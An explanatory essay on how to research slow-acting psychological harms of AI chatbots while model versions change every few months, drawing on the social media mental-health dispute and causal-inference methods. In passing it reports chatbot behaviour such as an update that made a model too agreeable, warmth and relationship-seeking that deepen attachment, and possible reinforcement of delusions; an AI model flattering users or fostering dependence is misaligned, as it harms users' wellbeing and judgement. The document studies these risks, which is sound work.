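# How to study slow psychological harms from AI when the models keep changing

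## Slow harms and short-lived models

People use AI chatbots for homework, office work, advice and company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described its default model in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) as the "daily driver" of hundreds of millions of people. Some researchers worry that months or years of such use could make people lonelier, more dependent, or worse at things they used to do for themselves. A company can check in an afternoon whether a model gives out dangerous instructions, but it takes much longer to find out whether two years of talking to it have weakened someone's friendships.

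Slow-acting harm is damage that builds up with repeated use or appears only long after use began. Studying it takes a long time, but companies now replace model versions every few months. A model version is one particular trained model together with its system prompt (hidden instructions that the company places before each conversation), its memory of the user and its safeguards. By the time researchers have measured the effect of one version, most people are using another.

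### How slow harms unfold

In the simplest pattern, damage adds up with use. A programmer who lets a chatbot write all the code gets a little less practice every day, and no single day makes a noticeable difference. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, point out that this kind of loss can't be seen within any one session, because it comes from practice that did not happen.

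Other harms appear after a delay, with little to measure in the meantime. Asbestos, for example, can cause cancer decades after exposure. For chatbots, the examples are still hypothetical. Suppose a fourteen-year-old discusses every quarrel with a chatbot and never with the friend involved. Her wellbeing scores might look fine for years, and the harm might only appear at twenty, when she shares a flat and struggles to settle disagreements with her flatmates. ChatGPT is only four years old, so nobody has yet followed such a user from fourteen to twenty.

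Some harms become visible only when people stop using a model. Quartz (2026) reported that when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, users petitioned to get it back, and some called it a best friend. Petitions are weak evidence of harm, because signers are self-selected and people can miss a product that didn't harm them. But these petitions do show an attachment that a survey of contented users a month earlier could easily have missed. Loss of skill can also go unnoticed while people still have the tool, because the work they do with it looks as good as ever.

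These patterns call for different studies. If harm accumulates, heavier users should gradually become worse off than lighter ones, and a study of moderate length may detect the start of that gap. If harm is delayed, there is no early gap to detect. To find harm on withdrawal, researchers have to measure people before and after the product goes away, or take it away themselves in an experiment.

### Four groups of long-term effects

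Mitchell and colleagues use the term "longitudinal effects" for impacts that grow, or only appear, as a person keeps interacting with a chatbot. They sort these effects into four groups.

| Group | Effects | Why they take time to show |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective (feelings and relationships) | Attachment to the AI as if to a person; emotional dependence that displaces human contact | The bond strengthens as the system remembers more; social habits shift only under sustained use |
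| Cognitive | Loss of skill from handing over reasoning and memory; too much trust in AI output | Skills fade without practice; trust creeps up with habit |
| Epistemic (beliefs and values) | Reinforced delusions; converging political or moral views; persuasion spread thinly over many sessions; drift in a person's goals | Small shifts compound, and checks on single sessions miss them |
| Clinical | New or worsened anxiety, depression or suicidal thinking; compulsive use | Escalation is visible only along a person's whole trajectory |

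One of their examples shows why elapsed time matters. A user brings up signs of mental distress ten times. If this happens in one conversation, the user may just be curious about the subject, but if it is spread over ten weekly conversations, the user may be in trouble. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, so a safety test that covers only the text of one session cannot tell them apart.

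The grouping is useful as a checklist but should not be relied on for much more. The evidence for its entries is uneven. Some of the support for skill loss, for example, comes from older research on satellite navigation. The categories also overlap. Mitchell and colleagues put delusions under beliefs, but a psychiatrist would probably call them clinical. The chatbot studies they cite as examples of following people under planned conditions lasted three to twelve weeks, which is short for effects that supposedly take months or years.

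They expect chatbots to pose larger risks than earlier technologies because chatbots personalise their replies, remember past conversations, and lead people to treat them as human. A company can change any of these properties in an update.

### The basic tools

Suppose researchers want to know whether chatting with an AI companion every day makes people lonelier. In a cohort study, they follow a group of people over time and record, without intervening, how much they use the chatbot and how lonely they become. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign who gets the chatbot. Both designs need a comparison group of people who are as similar as possible to the users but use the chatbot less or not at all. Loneliness also changes with exams, winters and house moves, so without a comparison group, a rise among users is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it.

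Cohort studies have trouble establishing cause and effect because either confounding or reverse causation can produce the same correlation that real harm would. Confounding occurs when something else causes both AI use and the outcome. A divorce, for example, can push someone towards a chatbot and also make them lonely, even if the chatbot adds nothing to the loneliness. Reverse causation occurs when the outcome leads to the use, as when people who are already lonely seek out a companion app.

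Random allocation deals with both, on average, because the result of a coin toss is unrelated to events such as a divorce. Mitchell and colleagues list the main weaknesses of trials: participants drop out, they may behave differently when they know that researchers are logging their chats, and the trials tend to be short. Few people would probably agree to be randomly assigned to three years without chatbots.

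Loneliness questionnaires have arbitrary scales, so researchers usually report effect sizes in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 10 points and the chatbot group ends up 2 points lonelier than the comparison group, the effect is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the chatbot group would then be lonelier than about 58% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected with no effect. That is a small shift for one person, but it could matter a good deal across hundreds of millions of users.

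A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect 95% of the time if the same study were repeated many times. More participants make it narrower. With 100 people in each group, an estimate of 0.2 has an interval from about −0.08 to 0.48, so the data are compatible with no effect. With 1,000 in each group, the interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.29. Studies of small, slow effects therefore need many participants as well as a long follow-up, which makes them expensive and slow to set up.

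### What changes when "the model" changes

The most obvious change is to a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. New weights often come with a new name, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list six general updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025, all under that name. OpenAI wrote of the first update that it would like to tell users exactly how the responses differed, but that working this out was still a research problem. The last went out on 25 April 2025, and OpenAI reversed it four days later because the model had become too agreeable. If researchers had surveyed participants on the first of each month, the whole episode would have fallen between two surveys.

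OpenAI also changes behaviour through the system prompt, as it did in January 2026 to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. It has changed memory too. Personalisation based on past chats reached paying users of GPT-5.5 Instant first and free users in June 2026, and the free version draws on fewer chats. In July 2026 OpenAI released new voice models that can listen and speak at the same time, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

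Safeguards are especially awkward for researchers because companies aim them at the outcomes the researchers want to measure. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise emotional distress better and point people towards crisis services. In January 2026 it began using a separate model to guess which accounts belong to minors, so it could apply teenage safeguards to them. A researcher tracking distress among teenagers across those months would measure the combined effects of the chatbot and the new protections.

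Default settings also change. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time one of its models spends reasoning before it answers, and by mistake shortened a longer setting as well. Its release notes list both changes and the fix under 4 February. Without a dated log of such changes, an outside researcher has little chance of linking a shift in users' behaviour to its cause.

Even on a single day, one product name can cover several systems. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, the standard setting may pass a hard question to a slower reasoning model, subscribers on two of the plans drop to a smaller model after 160 messages in three hours, and users can choose among tones such as "Friendly" and "Efficient". Old conversations continue on the new model after an upgrade. In August 2026 OpenAI used one version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat and another, with the same name, for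 its work and coding tools.

It is unclear whether changes this small affect anyone's mental health. In *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the news site Axios observed that even subtle changes to tone, accuracy or memory can set off a backlash, and suggested that a more personal default could increase reliance. A change that users notice is worth recording, but their reaction is not yet evidence that the new version does them more or less harm.

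### A three-year study beside the release calendar

Suppose researchers set out in December 2023 to study how ChatGPT affects loneliness. On fairly optimistic assumptions, they would need nine months to apply for a grant and hear back, six for ethics approval and recruitment, twelve to follow their participants, and nine for analysis, peer review and publication. The table compares that schedule with the default models on ChatGPT's free plan, using dates mainly from OpenAI's notes.

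| From | Free-plan default | Where the study stands |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Still the default when the grant application begins |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Waiting for the funding decision |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Sixth month of follow-up |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Ninth month of follow-up |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Tenth month of follow-up |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 | Analysis begins |
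| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Writing up |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Peer review |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | Final revisions, with publication at the end of November |

The three years span nine default versions. The researchers wrote their proposal with GPT-3.5 in mind, but it was never the default during the twelve-month follow-up. Participants instead had four default versions, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. OpenAI generally removes an old model from ChatGPT 90 days after its successor arrives. It removed GPT-5.2, the last of the four, on 12 June 2026, so none of the default versions the researchers had studied was available in ChatGPT when the study was published.

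OpenAI has also been replacing its default model more often. GPT-3.5 was the free default for about seventeen months and GPT-4o for about fifteen. Between August 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI replaced the default six times, or roughly once every ten weeks. If that continues, a three-year study starting now will see about fifteen replacements, and even a twelve-week study will usually run into one. In late November 2026, OpenAI released another model, a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for everyday conversation, according to Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026). All of these counts understate the changes people experienced, since they leave out updates under an unchanged name and the smaller models that take over when a user reaches a limit.

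*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026), a report on a school trial of an AI tutor, uses the term "intervention drift" for the change in the system under study between the start of a study and the use of its results. It distinguishes drift from evaluation lag, which is the wait for credible evidence. Lag is an old complaint about research on digital technology. Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias warn, according to a University of Cambridge summary of their argument, that such research can be out of date before it is finished. Drift is a separate problem because even a sound study can describe a product that no longer exists.

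The usual statistics don't account for a change of model. A confidence interval covers only chance variation among the people in the study. If the estimate for GPT-4o was 0.2, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.29, those figures stay the same when OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, but a reader who wants to know about GPT-6 Luna should be much less sure than the interval suggests.

It is hard to say how much less sure we should be of a finding once the model has changed. Harrison and colleagues do not treat every software update as a new product. They note that in tutoring, the underlying model may change quickly while functions such as feedback and adaptive practice stay much the same. Something similar may hold for companionship. A chatbot that remembers its users and is always available may affect them in much the same way whichever model it runs on, or a change in how readily it flatters them may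 alter the effect entirely. Researchers can estimate the between-version variation, which is how much the true effect differs from one model version to another, only if they have recorded which version each person was using.

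## What the dispute over social media and mental health teaches

Researchers have argued for years over whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and people who study AI use will likely face the same problems. In both cases the product spread to hundreds of millions of people before good studies were in place, and the harm people fear develops slowly. The social media dispute has lasted partly because the question is hard and partly because researchers made avoidable mistakes in how they framed it, measured use and designed experiments.

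### Two different questions

Teenagers' mental health got worse in many Western countries during the 2010s, as smartphones became common. The psychologist Jean Twenge was among the first to connect the two. In *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012*, Twenge (2020) reviewed the American trends and suggested ways digital media could have contributed. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known version of the case in *The Anxious Generation*.

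Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, separate two questions. The "product safety question" is whether ordinary use puts young people at substantially higher risk. The "historical trends question" is whether the spread of social media was a major cause of the decline in mental health across whole populations. They answer yes to both, but concede that the historical question is harder because surveys and experiments run today cannot show on their own what caused a trend that began over a decade ago. The answers can also differ, since a product could hurt many of its users and still explain little of a national trend.

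### The case for large harm

Haidt and Rausch draw on surveys of young people, testimony from parents and clinicians, internal company documents, and four kinds of academic study, which they summarise in After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* (2026). In a British survey of 10,904 fourteen-year-olds, depression was about twice as common among those who used social media for at least five hours a day as among those who used it for under an hour. Among girls the ratio was 2.65. Among 6,595 American adolescents followed over time, heavy use predicted later increases in symptoms such as anxiety and depression. A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of studies) of 32 experiments found that cutting down on social media reduced such symptoms, although most of the experiments lasted only a week or two. High-speed internet reached some regions of Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States before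 others, and young people's mental health worsened as it arrived.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much they would have to be paid to give up an app for a month. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the students imagined that most others on campus would quit too, the average fell below zero, meaning they would pay to have everyone leave. So people may be better off if everyone quits an app, even when quitting alone would make them worse off.

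The broadband studies cover whole populations over years, which is rare. But fast internet also brings games, films and pornography, so these studies can't isolate the effects of social media. The Happier Lives Institute (2026), a wellbeing research group, notes that most of the evidence in the World Happiness Report, which includes Haidt and Rausch's chapter, is either correlational or about internet use in general.

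Haidt and Rausch ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, under which the more probable account wins. They argue that wrongly restricting social media would do children little harm, whereas wrongly calling it safe would be catastrophic. The standard matters because someone who demands proof beyond reasonable doubt could accept every study they cite and still not conclude that social media is harmful.

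### The case that effects are small or unproven

In *The great rewiring*, a review of Haidt's book for *Nature*, the developmental psychologist Candice Odgers (2024) wrote that science does not support the book's claim of an epidemic caused by digital technology, and that blaming social media might distract from the real causes. She thinks the studies that follow people over time show the reverse effect, in which teenagers who already have mental health problems go on to use social media more. Haidt's side disputes this in After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, citing a large American cohort in which earlier disorders did not predict later use. They accept that some studies find effects in both directions.

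The international evidence is also mixed. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Executive summary*, from the World Happiness Report, that outside North America and Western Europe young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', even though social media is just as common. Haidt and Rausch cite a different measure, the life satisfaction of fifteen-year-olds, which fell between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of 47 countries and territories. Both findings can be true, because the first compares young people with adults and the second compares fifteen-year-olds in 2018 with those in 2015.

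Vuorre et al. add that every generation seems to have its own alarm, including earlier ones about dime novels and radio dramas. This pattern is a reason to ask for good evidence, but it doesn't show whether the present alarm is false.

### How a specification curve works

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published the most influential sceptical analysis in 2019. They were worried that large surveys give researchers too many choices. A survey may contain dozens of questions about mood and several about screens, and researchers who choose among them after seeing the data can produce almost any finding. Specification-curve analysis addresses this by running every defensible version of the analysis. *Improving Transparency*, Orben's thesis chapter on the same work, describes the steps.

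1. **List the choices.** The British survey had 24 wellbeing questions for teenagers and 25 for their caregivers, and a researcher could average any subset of either. There were six ways to measure technology use, and two options for control variables (other factors, such as household income, that the analysis adjusts for): include them or leave them out. That makes 6 × (2²⁴ − 1 + 2²⁵ − 1) × 2 = 603,979,752 possible analyses.
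2. **Run them.** Each analysis gives an estimate of how wellbeing varies with technology use. Sorted from most negative to most positive, the estimates form the curve, and the median is the usual summary.
3. **Test against chance.** Orben removed the estimated association from the data, so that technology use and wellbeing had no link, and then drew 500 random samples and repeated the whole procedure on each. If the real median is larger than the medians from these samples, chance is a poor explanation for it.
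4. **Compare with other things.** Orben added this step herself. She ran the same analysis on factors such as bullying, sleep and wearing glasses, to give readers a sense of scale.

The three surveys covered 355,358 adolescents in total. The table gives the median associations. A value of −0.035 means that a teenager one standard deviation higher in technology use scored, on average, 0.035 standard deviations lower in wellbeing.

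| Survey | Defensible analyses | Median, all technology | Median, social media only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | 372 | −0.035 | No separate question |
| Monitoring the Future (US) | 40,966 | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | About 604 million, of which Orben ran 20,004 | −0.032 | −0.056 |

None of the 500 random samples gave a larger median than the real data in any of the surveys, so there probably is an association. But technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, so knowing how much teenagers use screens barely helps to predict how they feel. In one of the American surveys, bullying had an association with wellbeing more than four times as large, and eating potatoes had a negative association almost as large as that of technology use. In the British survey, wearing glasses had a larger negative association than technology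 use did. Few people think that eating potatoes makes teenagers unhappy, so correlations of this size can evidently come from something other than harm.

The choices mattered a great deal. In the British data the median was −0.068 without control variables and −0.005 with them. It was −0.046 when teenagers rated their own wellbeing and about zero when caregivers did. One possible reason for the second difference is that unhappy teenagers also give gloomier or less accurate accounts of their screen time. Orben also found that the choices Twenge and colleagues made for social media in an earlier analysis put their result at the 12th percentile of the curve, so most alternatives would have given a less negative result.

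### How a small average can hide a large risk

Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020) disputed the conclusion in *Underestimating digital media harm*. Part of their side's objection is to measuring effects by variance explained, which is the square of a correlation and so makes small correlations look much smaller. Twenge notes that a correlation of 0.2 is twice as large as one of 0.1, but explains four times as much variance (4% compared with 1%).

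Suppose 100 teenagers out of 1,000 are heavy users, and 20% of the heavy users have depression, compared with 10% of the others. Heavy users have double the risk. But 90 of the 110 depressed teenagers are not heavy users, and 80 of the 100 heavy users are not depressed, so heavy use is a poor predictor of depression. The correlation between the two is about 0.1, and heavy use explains about 0.9% of the variance in depression. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would be responsible for 10 of the 110 cases, and the same share of cases in a large country would be a lot of teenagers.

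This is close to what happened. The same British survey produced both the finding that heavy users had twice the risk and the finding of 0.4%. Both descriptions can be true, and neither shows that social media caused anything.

Another complaint is about which analyses belong on the curve. Haidt and Rausch are concerned with heavy social media use and depression in girls, and they object to "blending", in which researchers mix in television, general wellbeing, or boys and adults. Orben's own table partly supports them. In the British data, hours of social media use explained a median of 0.9% of the variation, about twice the figure for technology overall. That is still small, but it is the more relevant figure.

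The control variables, which included closeness to parents and attitudes to school, are also a problem. Adjusting for closeness removes some of the harm from the estimate if social media makes teenagers unhappy partly by pulling them away from their parents. But if teenagers who are already distant from their parents spend more time online, failing to adjust exaggerates the harm. A researcher can't determine from one survey's data whether to adjust.

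A specification curve is a good way to stop researchers from picking the result they like, but Orben is clear that it doesn't solve every problem. Its median is only as relevant as the analyses included. The researchers in this dispute would have done better to agree on the exposure, the outcome and the group first, and then draw a curve for that question alone.

Literature reviews have not settled the dispute, partly because they draw on different studies. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports cited similar types of research but shared less than 1% of their sources, and they reached different conclusions. A recent scoping review, *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health*,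 found that weak methods still limit causal claims, but it also documented risks such as cyberbullying and sextortion.

### The deactivation experiments

Experiments avoid the argument over control variables. Hunt Allcott and co-authors published the first large one in 2020. Some of its 1,637 participants left Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections, and their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations relative to those who stayed.

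*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger version of the experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. The team recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off that platform for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

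People who left Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. That would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, roughly a fifth of the benefit of an average psychological intervention. The gain from leaving Instagram was 0.041, which did not reach the team's threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested.

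Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 standard deviations from leaving Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group by age and sex. The team had not planned that comparison in advance, and some subgroup will usually stand out by chance. But young women on Instagram were the group critics had already been worried about. The experiment included nobody under 18, so it provides no direct evidence about younger teenagers.

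The team also tracked some participants' phones. People who left Instagram moved all of the time they saved to other apps, and people who left Facebook moved about three-quarters of it. The experiment therefore mostly compared one app with others, so a small effect does not mean that time on a phone is harmless.

Smaller experiments disagree. Estimates from seven earlier ones averaged 0.11 but ranged from 0.02 to 0.47. In *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, participants who cut their smartphone use for a little over a week became less lonely and less stressed, while those who cut only social media benefited little. Depression did not improve in either group.

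### What a few weeks away cannot show

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, give the example of Duolingo, the language-learning app. If long-time users stopped for a week, they would still speak about as well as before, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, if years of social media use have changed someone's habits or self-image, a month off may not change them back. Hysteresis is the technical term for an effect that does not reverse when its cause is removed.

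In an experiment on X, switching users from a chronological feed to the platform's algorithm changed their political views, but switching other users from the algorithm to a chronological feed did not. An experiment that only removed the algorithm would therefore have found no effect on political views.

Short trials can show the opposite of the long-term effect. Smokers who quit tend to become irritable and gain weight within two weeks, so a two-week trial of quitting would make smoking look good for them.

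Social media's effect on a person also depends on whether the people around her use it. A girl who leaves Instagram while her friends stay on it may miss invitations and gossip, and she still lives among people whose habits Instagram has shaped. Her experience is weak evidence of what would happen if the whole class left. Effects that spread between people can be much larger than direct ones. When Facebook showed American users that their friends had voted, this produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through friends.

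### Whether trials should outrank other evidence

Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that many scientists are mistaken to treat randomised trials as the best evidence by default when studying social media. Trials also rest on assumptions, including that one participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome and that the effect being measured is the one people care about. The researchers expect violations of these assumptions to push most estimates towards zero, so a run of null results may reflect the method's limitations more than the platform's actual effects.

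They don't want to abandon trials. They accept that a trial of a few weeks off social media can properly inform one person's decision to take a break. For larger questions, they propose randomising whole communities, running longer trials, and combining methods that rest on different assumptions. If a trial and an observational study then agree, a single faulty assumption is less likely to have produced the result.

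The best evidence against relying on surveys comes from Allcott and colleagues, who were not responding to the dispute. They ran an experiment, then analysed their data as if they hadn't, first by comparing heavier and lighter users and then by following individuals over time. The resulting estimates were biased in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. The survey and experimental results may differ because surveys capture years of use and the experiment covered only five weeks, but in that case nobody has a way to check the survey estimates.

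The claim that the bias is towards zero is also open to doubt. People know when they have given up Instagram, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. If every null result is blamed on the method, no trial can count as evidence against the harm. Anyone who believes in a large long-term effect should say beforehand what result would change their mind.

A large trial should give the best evidence of how a few weeks of use affects an individual. A good natural experiment gives much better evidence than a short trial of individuals about how five years of use affects a school, because the short trial answers a different question. The social media dispute went wrong because people on both sides used evidence about the first effect to argue about the second.

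### What carries over to AI

Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, want researchers to fix these problems before the expected surge in studies on children and AI. They propose to appraise existing reviews for recurring weaknesses, identify the methodological problems that cause them, address those problems with robust methods in new AI studies, and interpret the results within a shared framework, in measured, incremental steps. They also stress that young people both shape and are shaped by the technologies they use.

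Przybylski is a co-author, and the paper's reference to a "misunderstanding of social media harms" reflects a view that Haidt would reject. Its advice on method is useful whoever is right. The call for incremental steps is more debatable, because waiting lets the harm continue if it is real. Orben and J. Nathan Matias have proposed acting on "minimum viable evidence" for that reason.

The advice from social media research changes for AI chatbots because most conversations with them are private and one-to-one. A chatbot's replies to one person don't depend on whether that person's friends use it, so trials of individuals should have less spillover. Some will remain, since a teenager who confides in a chatbot may have less to say to a friend who doesn't use one. Privacy also makes exposure harder to study, because researchers can look at public posts on Instagram but need users or companies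 to hand over chats. The replies also differ for every participant.

The other big difference is that AI changes faster than social media did. When Facebook reached American colleges in 2004 and 2005, students' mental health worsened by an estimated 0.085 standard deviations. But Facebook had no news feed then, and Allcott and colleagues caution that its effects could be quite different now. A finding about AI can go out of date in the same way within months.

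The checklist below pairs each failure with a design choice that would prevent it, or at least make it less likely. Measuring people before they start using AI is the most urgent choice, because researchers can't do it later.

| Failure | Design choice |
|---|---|
| Using evidence about individual risk to explain a national trend, or the reverse | Write down the target question first: the effect of what, compared with what, in whom, over what time |
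| Lumping television, games and social media together as "technology" | Record companionship, schoolwork, coding and other uses of AI separately |
| Reporting only the average effect | Name the groups most likely to suffer harm, recruit enough of them, and report how many people cross a clinical threshold |
| Choosing among thousands of analyses after seeing the data | Register the main analysis in advance and publish a specification curve for that question alone |
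| Asking the same person to recall both use and mood | Take use from logs, and get some outcomes from parents, friends or tests |
| Comparing heavy and light users at one moment | Measure people before they start, then repeatedly, to see what changes first |
| Treating a few weeks off as the reverse of years of use | Randomise when new users start, where that is ethical, and keep following them |
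| Randomising individuals when friends affect each other | Randomise classes, schools or friendship groups |
| Applying a result to later versions of the product | Log the model version and date of every conversation, and repeat the study on new versions |
| Reviewing different sets of studies | Keep one open register of studies, with agreed rules for what goes in |

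## Deciding which effect to study

Two recent experiments seem to conflict on whether AI makes people lonely. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some got a chatbot that behaved like a friend and others got a cool, formal one. The two groups finished with about the same scores on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection.

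Both results can be right. Zhao and colleagues compared having AI with not having it, whereas Kirk and colleagues compared one style of AI with another. If every chatbot made people slightly lonelier regardless of its style, we would expect both findings. The question "Does AI use harm people?" covers both comparisons, and also whether a particular model version does harm.

### Three target questions

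The version question is how one model version affects people, compared with another version or with no AI. A company needs the answer when it decides whether to release, fix or withdraw a model. The answer is useful to the company only while that version is in service, which has recently been about ten weeks for ChatGPT's free default model. But a court hearing a claim that GPT-4o injured someone may need it years later.

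The best design for the version question is to randomise people between frozen models, but researchers often can't get them. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had experience with studies of how AI affects people's performance, nearly all of them randomised trials. One described a model that began refusing many more requests while the team was still designing its study. The model's name hadn't changed, but the earlier snapshot was no longer available. Some interviewees want companies to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study.

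Even with a frozen model, the version question is poorly suited to slow-acting harms. GPT-5.3 was the free default for about two months, so hardly anyone will ever use it for two years. A trial could keep a copy running that long, but it would measure the effect of an exposure that barely exists outside the trial. The version question is better suited to harms that appear within weeks.

The trait question is about the effect of a trait that many versions share, such as flattery or relationship-seeking. Developers need the answer when they decide how the next model should behave, and regulators need it if they want to write rules that outlast a product. To study relationship-seeking, Kirk and colleagues took one open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and added a steering vector, which adjusts the model's internal activity to turn a trait up or down. They set it at five levels from −1 to +1. Because everyone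 used the same underlying model, they could attribute differences between the groups to the trait.

The warmer settings made people more attached. Participants' sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than with the colder settings. But attachment peaked at a setting of 0.5 and was lower at the maximum, so applying the result to a new model requires knowing which setting that model matches. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a setting of about 0.28, so a somewhat warmer successor would be closer to the peak.

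A finding about a trait stays useful for as long as companies build models with that trait, provided the trait works in much the same way in all of them. That is a big assumption, because Llama-3.1-70B is far smaller than the leading models, and the same warmth might have a stronger effect in a more capable model. Repeating the trial on two or three different models would test the assumption.

Trait trials can also miss effects that every version has. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised models, participants felt closer to the model and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on. Several changes over time were about the same size in every group. They may come from something all the models had in common, or just from taking part in a study. A group without AI would help separate these two causes.

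The access question is what happens to people who have access to whatever AI is current, compared with people who don't. Parents, schools and governments mostly need the answer to this question. A parent who lets a fourteen-year-old use ChatGPT can't choose which version the child will be using at sixteen.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment addresses the access question because it blocked more than thirty assistants at once. Participants mostly used AI for practical tasks, and those who gave it up for two weeks saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. If that is why they became less lonely, the effect could persist through many model updates, since any competent assistant can answer questions people would otherwise ask a colleague. The evidence is still fairly weak because the participants knew they had given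 up AI, the experiment was short, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from the reported p-value runs from roughly −0.19 to −0.01.

Cohort studies can also address the effect of access, but they are prone to confounding. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and linked sustained companionship to lower wellbeing. The result covers whatever versions people used during that year. Everyone was already a user at the start, so the study did not compare people with and without access. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, which further limits what the study can show about the effect of access.

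| Target question | Who needs the answer | How long it stays useful | Suitable designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version: what does this model do? | Companies deciding on a release or withdrawal; courts | Weeks or months for decisions about the product; years for claims about past harm | Randomise people between frozen models |
| Trait: what does flattery, or memory, do? | Developers; regulators writing general rules | Probably years, if the trait works alike across models | Randomise the level of the trait, on more than one model |
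| Access: what does having current AI do? | Parents, schools, employers, governments | Until the mix of versions or uses changes much | Randomise access or time off; follow users and non-users |

Most of the funding for studying slow-acting harm should go to the access and trait questions. Researchers can study both in one trial by randomly assigning people to no AI, a version of the AI with little of the trait, or a version with a lot of it.

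### Averages over several versions

The usual methods for estimating causal effects assume that a treatment comes in one version, or that differences between versions don't affect the outcome. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) explains what researchers can still learn when this is false. Its main example is surgery, where the result depends partly on the surgeon. Researchers could count each surgeon as a separate treatment, but a patient who can't choose the surgeon needs to know the average result across the surgeons who might operate. So does a health service that can't give every operation to its best surgeon.

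They proved that the ordinary methods can estimate this average even if nobody recorded who operated, as long as the researchers adjust for the right confounders. The access question has the same form, with model versions in place of surgeons. Béal and Latouche (2020), in *Causal inference with multiple versions of treatment and application to personalized medicine*, derive the average as a sum over versions. In the simplest case, with two versions and similar people using each, it is:

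average effect = (A's share of use × A's effect) + (B's share of use × B's effect)

Suppose version A raises loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and version B lowers it by 0.05.

| A's share | B's share | Calculation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × (−0.05) | +0.07 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × (−0.05) | −0.02 |

The average effect has changed sign, although neither version's effect has changed. The average is zero when version A accounts for a third of use. Two teams could therefore run perfect studies a year apart and reach opposite conclusions about whether AI makes people lonely.

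VanderWeele and Hernan conclude that a statement such as "treatment is on average better than control" is ambiguous, because it always depends on how people currently come to receive each version. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) likewise limits such a result to settings with the same mix of versions as the study. Researchers who know the effects of versions A and B can recalculate the average effect for a new mix of the two. If the company releases version C, they also need an estimate of its effect.

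When researchers adjust for confounders, they have to include anything that affects both whether people use AI and which version they get, even if it doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. Suppose half of a population has an AI licence from work, and the licence affects loneliness only through AI use. Of the people with a licence, 80% use AI, always version B. Of those without one, 20% use AI, always version A. Four-fifths of all users are then on B, so comparing users with non-users gives an effect of −0.02, which is correct for the people who use AI now. But if everyone used AI, half would be on each version and the average effect would be +0.025. To find that figure, researchers have to compare users with non-users separately among people with and without a licence, and then average the two results.

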